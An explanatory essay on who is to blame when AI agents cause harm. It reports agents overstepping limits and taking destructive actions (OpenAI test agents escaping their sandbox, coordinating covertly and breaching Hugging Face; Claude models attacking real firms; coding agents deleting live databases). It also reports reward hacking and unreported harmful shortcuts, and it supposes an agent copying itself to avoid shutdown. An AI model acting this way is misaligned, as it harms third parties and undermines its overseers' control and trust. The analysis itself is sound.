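# Blame for AI Harm: Capabilities Granted on Purpose and Behaviour Nobody Intended

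## The question and four kinds of case

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Agents send messages, run programs, log in to other services and spend money. When an agent does harm, somebody has to decide who is responsible. The people behind the agent may have deliberately given it the power it used, or the agent may have pursued something nobody asked for, using means nobody gave it. Lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this difference should change who is blamed and how much.

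Suppose a wholesale firm sets up an agent to handle its bills. It gives the agent access to the company mailbox and authority to pay invoices of up to $10,000 each, and the payment software blocks anything larger. On Monday the finance manager tells the agent to clear all overdue accounts by Friday. By Friday $180,000 has left the firm's bank account, the payroll run fails, and sixty employees go without their wages. Nobody at the firm or at the company that trained the model wanted this. The agent could have produced this outcome in several ways, and the disagreement is about whether it matters for blame which one occurred.

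### Who stands behind the agent, and what it can reach

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, divide the parties behind an agent into three roles. The developer trains the model, which broadly sets what it can do and how it tends to behave. The deployer builds and runs the system around the model, including its standing instructions, tools and interface. The user starts a particular run and gives it a goal. One party can fill several roles. In the invoice case, the AI company is the developer, and the firm is the deployer and, through its finance manager, also the user.

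The same white paper has an example of how blame gets lost among these parties. A user tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. Each party can blame another, because the developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have made the assistant wait for approval, the user could have withheld the power to buy things, and even the airline could have required a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they think which one depends on the setting. A diagnostic agent in a hospital may put more responsibility on the doctor who uses it, while a similar agent in a consumer app may put more on the app's maker.

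What an agent can do depends on its surroundings as well as its model. An affordance is something a system can do because of the tools, permissions, credentials and connections within its reach. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues built their scheme for auditors around this idea in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They separate what a system could do given any affordances (its absolute capabilities) from what it can do with its current ones (its contextual capabilities). A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat, but not the contextual capability until somebody loads it. A system's reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it might gain for itself. For example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web has the reachable capability to add them, because it can find a calculator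 online.

How a system got an affordance also matters for blame. A granted capability is an affordance that a developer or deployer gave the system on purpose, like the mailbox and the payment authority. An acquired capability is one that the system found or obtained for itself and that nobody meant it to have. If the agent talks a bookkeeper into sending it a password, the password gives it an acquired capability. This is plausible because any system that can send email can ask people for things, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) advises planning for future systems that manipulate ill-informed users into giving them more affordances. Where a task needs an affordance, the playbook suggests narrowing it through permissions. The firm's $10,000 ceiling is such a permission, and it works because the payment software enforces it. If the firm had only instructed the agent to stay below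 $10,000, the agent could still have made larger payments.

Emergent misbehaviour is harmful goal-directed behaviour that arose from training or circumstances and that nobody designed or asked for. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Owns This Agent?* that long-running agents may derive intermediate goals that make sense within the task but that their operators neither specified nor foresaw. The term "goal-directed" excludes plain malfunctions. An agent that swamps another company's server because of a badly written retry loop causes harm without pursuing a goal.

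"Responsible" also has at least four meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's list of its senses and gives conditions for each. Causal responsibility is the weakest. A party has it if what it did was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. By that test the AI company, the firm and the finance manager all caused the missing wages. Moral blame also requires that the party could have chosen otherwise, was in a position to foresee the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. Civil liability usually means paying compensation. In common law countries it arises mainly through negligence, where the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm that the duty covers. Criminal guilt needs a forbidden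 act together with *mens rea*, the state of mind that the crime requires, such as intention or recklessness. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both liability and blame, but *What's my role?* (2024) points out that vicarious responsibility, such as an employer's for an employee, can fall on a party that contributed nothing causally. Porter and colleagues also assume that the AI system can bear neither legal nor moral responsibility, since it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. On that assumption, if anyone is to blame, it is a person or an institution.

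### Two questions in one

The same harm can involve both granted capabilities and emergent behaviour, because "granted" describes the agent's means and "emergent" describes its goal. An agent can pursue its own goal with tools that its deployer deliberately gave it. It can also do exactly what its user told it to do, but with a password it should not have had. Each case therefore raises two questions: whether a person gave the system the means, and whether a person gave it the goal.

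Here, "the end" means the goal the agent was pursuing when it did the harm, not the harm itself. Nobody told the agent to leave sixty people unpaid, so if "unintended" meant only that nobody wanted the damage, every version of the invoice case would be unintended and there would be nothing to compare.

| | A person gave the end | Nobody gave the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person gave the means | Overdue bills: the agent pays 24 overdue invoices of $7,500 each. Every payment is below the ceiling, and together they empty the account that the wages come from. | Server bills: the agent finds an email about the firm's plan to shut it down next week. It orders server time, so that a copy of it can go on running, and pays the 24 bills of $7,500 each. |
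| Nobody gave the means | Borrowed password: one overdue invoice, for $180,000, is above the ceiling. The agent writes to a bookkeeper in the finance director's name, obtains the director's password and pays the invoice with it. | Server transfer: the agent obtains the password by the same trick and sends $180,000 to a server company, so that a copy of it can go on running. |

The loss and the people who suffer it are the same in all four cells, so any difference in the verdict has to come from the means or the end. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses a related split in an experiment on how people assign blame, where a human set both the goal and the method, only the goal, or neither.

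Some classifications put all four kinds of case in one category. Chocron and colleagues sort harm by the operator's intent, so they label any harm caused by a benign operator's agent "unintentional harm", whatever the agent was doing. This suits their purpose of tracing an agent to the account behind it, and they say explicitly that the label leaves open whether the operator is responsible.

Ngo (2024) makes a more direct challenge in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that proposes dropping the distinction between misuse (people using AI to do bad things) and misalignment (AI systems doing bad things on their own). Ngo argues that once AI systems are agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to go off and do something, and from then on misuse and misalignment look identical in many ways "except for the very first bit". The table partly supports this. On the bank's side, Overdue bills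 and Server bills are both 24 payments of $7,500, and an alarm at $100,000 a week would have caught either. Ngo therefore has a point about designing controls, but it doesn't carry over to blame, which depends a good deal on that first bit, including who set what going and what they knew at the time.

People also disagree about the word "accident". A 2023 blog post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is existential risk), objects that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable and so excuses developers and deployers, while "misuse" suggests a villain. The post instead expects harm to come from somewhat selfish people who accept a risk to everyone else for a large benefit to themselves. Several readers replied that people are often blamed for accidents. One gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and crashes through the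 front door of an IKEA. Another reader answered that road safety specialists are giving up the word because it sounds like an excuse. Both sides agree that an unintended harm can still be somebody's fault, so the table records only what people supplied, not whether they were at fault.

A fifth case, Wrong profile, fits none of the cells comfortably. Whoever set up the agent copied the finance director's permissions instead of a clerk's, so the ceiling was never in force, although everyone at the firm believed it was. The agent pays the overdue $180,000 invoice without deceiving anyone or bypassing any control.

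Somebody's action gave the agent the means, but nobody meant to provide them. The capability was not granted, since that requires a purpose, and "acquired" is an odd word for something the agent had from the start. Sharkey and colleagues' term "contextual capability" covers this case because it includes whatever the system can do now, whether somebody enabled it by accident or on purpose. That is sensible in an audit but unhelpful in a dispute about fault. Chocron and colleagues class such cases as operator-side failures, together with overbroad mandates like "resolve all complaints". That seems about right, because the firm could have found the mistake by reading its own settings, whereas to prevent Borrowed password it would have had to think of the trick first. Real incidents can be harder to classify than either case. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes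 a coding agent that deleted a company's production database with an access token that somebody had left in an unrelated file and the agent had found.

### Four candidate answers

How, then, should blame change as the means or the end drifts away from what people chose? There are four answers to test.

1. Blame is lower when the behaviour was unintended, because people can't fairly answer for what they neither chose nor foresaw.
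2. Blame is the same, because whoever sets an agent to work answers for what it does.
3. Blame is higher, because somebody released a system whose behaviour they could not predict.
4. Blame moves from the deployer to the developer without shrinking, because the developer made the thing that misbehaved.

The case for lower blame is clearest in negligence law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence is hard to prove against users, because the harm has to be foreseeable and an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. The paper accepts that the steps a task requires may be foreseeable, which would cover Overdue bills but probably not Server transfer. It also predicts that users will lose some of this protection as agents' failings become widely known, so the first answer may be weaker in a few years.

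California has enacted something close to the second answer. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), it knew of no defendant who had won with that plea, though Air Canada had tried it after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could book at full fare and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Business groups feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about foreseeability and other parties' fault, but the enacted text expressly allows it. The statute therefore removes one defence but is far from making blame equal in every cell. In Server transfer, the firm could not plead that the agent acted autonomously, but it could still argue that no reasonable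 firm would have foreseen what the agent did.

The premise for the third answer is in the 2023 blog post: "Failing to predict the particular failure mode encountered is no excuse." If developers or deployers know they can't predict what an agent will do and still give it access to a bank account, the ignorance that lowers their blame on the first answer is instead a reason to blame them. This shows that blame is no lower. Showing that it is higher takes a further step, because the firm in Overdue bills was also careless, and about something much easier to check.

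On the fourth, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies which host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. On the table's two questions, the firm in Server bills supplied the means, but the developer is the more natural candidate to answer for an agent that spends money to keep itself running, if anyone is. Anyone who shifts blame to the developer would still have to account for all of it, including any the firm bears for letting the agent make 24 payments without anyone looking at the total.

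The right answer may also depend on the kind of responsibility. In all five cases, the firm owes its employees their full wages whatever happened to the money, even if nobody committed a crime.

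## Incidents described both as human error and as rogue AI

The facts of the invoice cases are given, but in real incidents the parties often dispute both the facts and the blame. Four incidents that became public in 2026 each drew two kinds of explanation. In one kind, an AI system had done something nobody asked for, and in the other, people had got the permissions, set-up or monitoring wrong.

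### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, during a test of how well two OpenAI models could hack, agents running on those models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular security weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag.

OpenAI deliberately gave the agents many capabilities. Its technical report of 26 August describes a working computer environment with a command line, a browser and an internal store of software packages, which the agents reached with a shared credential. Some agents could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's public products can. OpenAI left off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in those products because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. Leaving off a filter removes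 something that might have stopped an agent from misusing its tools, though it gives the agent no new ones.

OpenAI had not granted direct internet access, contact between agents, or anything belonging to Hugging Face. The instructions were narrow too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that they told each agent to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. (Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI.)

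Between 8 and 13 July, the agents got around the controls on their environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

Agents had behaved like this before, and people at OpenAI had seen some of it. These are the main dates in the company's report:

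| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent whose task depends on files from the internet tries to get online and fails. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time an internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices some of the forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about probing inside the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find that its agents are using a message board. The on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run, and it continues. |
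| 5 July | After heavy agent activity knocks out the package store, responders find signs that an intruder has had administrator control of it. They take it offline, rebuild it and withdraw the shared credential. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the test down. |

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. But responders had found a message board on 27 June, and another team had seen one a month earlier. The company therefore had a warning that did not reach the people who needed it, which matters in judging whether the testing was reckless.

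The Stack reported two other warnings. On 1 July, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" and seize control of the machine they were running on. The Stack also cited a Financial Times report that someone had warned OpenAI that its approach to training could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

OpenAI then took about a week to learn what its agents had done (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already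 done so.

OpenAI's description of the cause changed slightly over the summer. Its first disclosure, on 21 July, described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test (OpenAI, 2026). The later technical report called the actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". It attributed them to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Calling this combination unexpected is generous, because ExploitGym's developers had already suspected that some of its tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicating in May.

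OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published on the same day as the technical report, refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed", but it also lists human failings. OpenAI had programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and used them on many training runs, but not on this test. The current version of those programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The post also says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, an admission that someone fell short of a standard, whereas the technical report says only that they "could have".

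Outsiders disagreed more sharply. NPR's headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, referred to rogue models, while TechCrunch's *How an OpenAI’s human mistake led to the AI-powered hack* (2026) blamed human error and cited security experts who faulted the way OpenAI had set up the test environment. The security company Bitdefender wanted OpenAI, not the AI, held accountable. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Afterwards, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told reporters he strongly believed that OpenAI had had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but his statement does not rule out carelessness.

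Two of the criticisms don't quite fit the record. Monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, although Jason Keirstead, a security executive interviewed by The Stack, thought nobody had been monitoring the environment at all. The problem was at least partly how people handled those alerts. The writer Cal Newport argued that no agent had gone rogue, because such systems are built to get around network restrictions and hack servers, and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. He is right about the systems' skills, but the agents' instructions prohibited what they did, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went ahead after another posted "GO" on the message board. A few others declined to take part.

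This incident belongs in the bottom row of the table because nobody gave the agents the means that did the damage. The earlier message board is less clear. Agents first built it without breaking into anything, using the shared credential that OpenAI had given them, so they put a granted capability to a use nobody had planned.

The column depends on how one describes the goal. If it was to pass the test, OpenAI supplied it, and the case resembles Borrowed password. However, Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of making contact the agents could produce the flag for any task. The agents believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. The scorer OpenAI was using never made this check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. OpenAI had asked for working attacks by an approved route.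 Deceiving the scorer was the agents' own goal, although training had rewarded similar shortcuts. The incident therefore belongs in the bottom right cell, with Server transfer, but close to the line between the columns.

### Anthropic's three incidents, disclosed on 30 July 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario and told it to break into another machine and retrieve a flag. The safeguards that come with the public models were off, as they had been at OpenAI.

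Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact connected, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag.

Three models met the same kind of mistake and behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
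- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the target was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

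Anthropic judges the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It says that better checks of the internet connection, live monitoring or reading the logs more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Unlike OpenAI's on-call staff, nobody overrode a warning, because nobody at either company knew of the misconfiguration. The transcripts did contain warnings, in which a model had written that its target was real, but nobody acted on them until July. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents either.

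That judgement seems fair for the third incident. It is harder to accept for the first, where the model continued after recognising a real company. Anthropic says the model assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but the post describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5's conduct was less than ideal, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. METR was due to review the transcripts, but the published account comes from Anthropic, whose own models and tests were at issue.

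Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It calls this part of a blameless review culture, in which a team looks for what caused an incident without assigning blame. So Anthropic is treating itself as solely responsible when deciding what to repair, but it isn't conceding that Irregular did nothing wrong.

A person set the goal, because Anthropic told Claude to break in and find a flag, and Claude kept to that task throughout. The internet connection is a case of Wrong profile, because it was there from the start and people had left it open by mistake. The credentials and other things the models then took from the three organisations were an acquired capability, though the models got them by doing roughly what the exercise had told them to do, against the wrong targets. The incidents therefore belong in the left-hand column, between the rows.

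Anthropic's models had been told something untrue about where they were, whereas OpenAI's agents had accurate instructions and went against them. That is a reason to put more of the blame on the people who ran the Anthropic test, at least up to the point where a model worked out the truth.

### PocketOS, April 2026

The deletion that Brinsa describes happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their bookings. A coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data, in about nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud hosting company. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

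The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a token (a password that programs use) that would let it. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. The agent's deletion erased live data and the backups stored in the same volume. The next morning, a Saturday, customers came to collect cars and the rental firms could not see who had booked them.

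Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against running destructive commands that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Crane calls this a confession. A model's explanation of its own action is weak evidence of what caused it, but Crane says the rule matches both Cursor's documented instructions and the project's own.

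Crane blames Cursor, which advertised protection against destructive actions, and Railway, whose interface deleted a live volume without asking for confirmation. He postpones discussing the responsibility of Anthropic's model, and says little about his own company's part except that it would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

Abdelwahab replied on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request had a valid token, so Railway's system carried it out, as it would have for any other program. He says that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that it had decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. He also concedes that Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the route the agent used allowed none. Railway has since added the delay to that route. Neither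 Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement when The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* appeared.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a token with narrower access, which matters for blame. Crane says that every Railway token gives access to the whole account. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, although the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to choose. If Railway is right, PocketOS could have limited the damage in advance by choosing a narrower token, but Railway had made it easy to choose the wrong one.

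Most of the warnings were public. Crane lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agent deleted things against instructions, including one from December 2025 after which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. He also quotes Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. All this is evidence against the two vendors, as Crane argues, but PocketOS could also have read it.

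Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway both confirmed the data was recovered, although The Deep Dive described a remaining gap of three months. The word "rogue" in Leib's headline suggests an agent with aims of its own, which nothing in Crane's account supports. On that account, PocketOS had set the agent to work in staging and left a powerful token where the agent could find it, so the Freedom of the Press Foundation isn't quite right to attribute the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production.

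PocketOS belongs in the bottom left cell. The agent was trying to do its job using a capability it had found for itself, so the nearest invented case is Borrowed password, without the trickery. But the firm in that case had kept its password from the agent, while PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it, which moves the incident some way towards Wrong profile.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

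The last incident did the least damage, and Amazon was the most insistent of the companies involved that AI was not the cause. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, failed in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes made by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. TechTarget quotes an anonymous source from that report as saying that Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

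In the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Changes like this normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineer had not needed it in this case. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that this made the incident a problem of access control, not AI autonomy.

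Amazon then published a reply attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. In the original report, Amazon had said only that a second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the two sides may have disagreed about what counts as affecting AWS.

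No specific warning before December is on record, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that one of the newspaper's sources called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only afterwards.

Amazon's comparison with other tools is partly right, because a person with the same excess permissions could have deleted the same environment. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. If the source is right about Kiro's plan, somebody or something also judged that deleting a live system was a good way to fix it, and an ordinary developer tool doesn't make that kind of judgement. Mandatory peer review helps with bad judgement as well as excess permissions, because a second person has to check a change before it reaches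 the live system, whether a person or an AI planned it.

Amazon built Kiro, deployed it and employed the engineer who was using it, so the "user error" explanation kept the blame within the company but moved it away from a product that Amazon sells. The same argument came up again in March 2026 over different incidents. Fortune reported that an internal Amazon document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor and that, according to CNBC, the reference disappeared before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon said that only one of those incidents had involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

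The Kiro incident belongs on the left of the table, because the engineers wanted an issue fixed and Kiro set about fixing it. Amazon's policy was to give Kiro the engineer's permissions, which suggests the top row and Overdue bills. But Amazon had not meant the engineer to have so many permissions, and the extra ones match Wrong profile. An outsider can't tell which permissions the deletion depended on.

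### How both descriptions can be true

"Human error" mostly explains how an agent came to be able to do the damage, while "rogue AI" mostly explains why it did that and not something harmless. Both can apply to the same incident, since Porter and colleagues' test of causation allows one event to have several causes. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its permissions had been narrower, and it would not have used the extra permissions if its plan had been better.

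Companies often stress whichever explanation suits them, human error or rogue AI. "User error" deflects blame from Amazon's product, as "operational failure" does from Anthropic's models. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, both of which he had chosen. OpenAI fits this pattern less well, since by August it was admitting to both misaligned models and missed warnings.

More rogue behaviour by an AI does not mean less human error. Of the four incidents, OpenAI's best fits the word "rogue", because the agents were pursuing something nobody had asked for and recognised that it was out of bounds. It is also the one in which staff had the clearest warning. They had traced the alert of 27 June to the test and let the run go on, so it is hard to accept that OpenAI is the least blameworthy of the companies involved. Yet it would be if the blame on people simply fell as a system's behaviour moved further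 from its instructions.

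## Specification gaming: the system does what was written, not what was meant

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective while defeating its purpose. Researchers also call it reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a developer scores a system's attempts at a task and adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. OpenAI's agents were attempting a version of it when they broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scorer. It seems easier to identify who is to blame for specification gaming than for other unintended behaviour, because somebody wrote the objective.

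### How an objective and its purpose come apart

Specification gaming starts when somebody wants something that is hard to measure. The wholesale firm wants its suppliers paid in a sensible order, with enough money left for everything else. No simple program can score that, so somebody chooses a proxy (a measurable stand-in), such as one point for each overdue account marked closed in the ledger. Training then favours whatever behaviour earns more points. A trained model can do something similar within a single task by searching for a plan that will pass the check it predicts.

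At first the proxy and the purpose improve together, because the obvious way to close an account is to pay it. They diverge when the agent finds a way to earn points that does nothing for the firm or harms it. The score keeps rising, so anyone who watches only the score will miss the change.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) collects some older cases. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting "powerups" instead of following the track. A robot meant to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, which tricked the program scoring it. People do this too, as when some universities rejected their best applicants to look more selective. For more examples, Skalse and colleagues refer readers to an extensive list by Victoria Krakovna and others (2020).

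### A hackable proxy in numbers

Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. A proxy is hackable if the agent could switch from one policy to another and thereby raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If $J_1$ is the proxy reward that a policy earns on average, and $J_2$ is the true reward, then the proxy is hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

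$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$ and $J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$.

Suppose the firm has $180,000 in the bank on Monday and needs $105,000 of it for Friday's payroll, which pays either all sixty employees or none. The remaining $75,000 covers ten of the 24 overdue invoices, which are for $7,500 each. The agent earns one point for each account that the ledger shows as closed. The true reward, with arbitrary weights, is one point for each supplier who is actually paid, minus one for each employee who goes without wages.

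| What the agent does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pays 10 invoices | 10 | 10 |
| Pays 11 invoices | 11 | 11 − 60 = −49 |
| Pays all 24 invoices | 24 | 24 − 60 = −36 |
| Marks all 24 accounts as closed and pays nobody | 24 | 0 |

The two columns are identical up to the tenth payment, so somebody who tested the agent in a week with only eight overdue invoices would conclude that counting closed accounts works. The eleventh payment adds one point to the proxy and subtracts 59 from the true reward. Real training runs can look like this. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

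The finance manager would probably call only the last row cheating, since the agent did pay the bills in the row above it, but the definition covers both. Patching the proxy may not be enough. If the firm deducts a point for each unpaid employee, paying all 24 invoices scores −36 and is no longer attractive. But marking all 24 accounts as closed still scores 24, compared with 10 for honestly paying ten, and leaves the firm worse off.

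Some omissions are harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms it cleans can raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but less true reward (1 against 2). Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as together they don't outweigh any single thing that stays in. The firm left out sixty people's wages, which together far outweigh any one supplier.

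Their main theorem is more pessimistic. If the agent can choose any policy, including those that leave some choices to chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless. The invoice agent shows why chance matters. Paying ten invoices earns 10 on both measures. Paying five and falsely closing four more earns 9 on the proxy and 5 on the true reward. Doing nothing earns 0 on both. The proxy and the true reward rank these three policies in the same order, so the proxy is unhackable if they are the only options. A fourth policy pays ten invoices with a probability of 70% and otherwise does nothing, so on average it earns 7 on both measures. Switching from this policy to the one with four false entries raises the proxy from 7 to 9 but lowers the true reward from 7 to 5.

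When the list of policies is finite, by contrast, useful unhackable proxies generally exist, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the exact condition. Two policies are too few, for example, because a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting either what the system can do or how hard they optimize it. The firm could limit the agent's permissions so that the payment software refuses any payment that would leave less than $105,000 in the bank before Friday. The agent then could not pay an eleventh invoice, however many points it would earn.

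Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. A hackable proxy makes hacking possible but doesn't guarantee it. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could in theory do its owner more good by solving climate change.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different test, which compares the trained system with a baseline such as typical human behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the baseline, but optimizing that proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the baseline. Suppose a clerk used to pay eight overdue invoices a week. An agent that pays ten and falsely closes the other fourteen has a true reward of 10, compared with the clerk's 8, so it is not reward hacking under this definition. The test may help a firm decide whether to keep the agent, but it is less help with blame,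 because fourteen suppliers are still waiting for money that the ledger shows as paid.

### How often current models do it

In June 2025 METR reported reward hacking by frontier models in realistic software engineering tasks. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), the report focused on OpenAI's o3 and released only three of the tasks. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* independently supported the result for o3. It compared five models in four scenarios, one adapted from METR's work, and found that o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to.

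Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

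The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place near the top means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is far too large to be noise.

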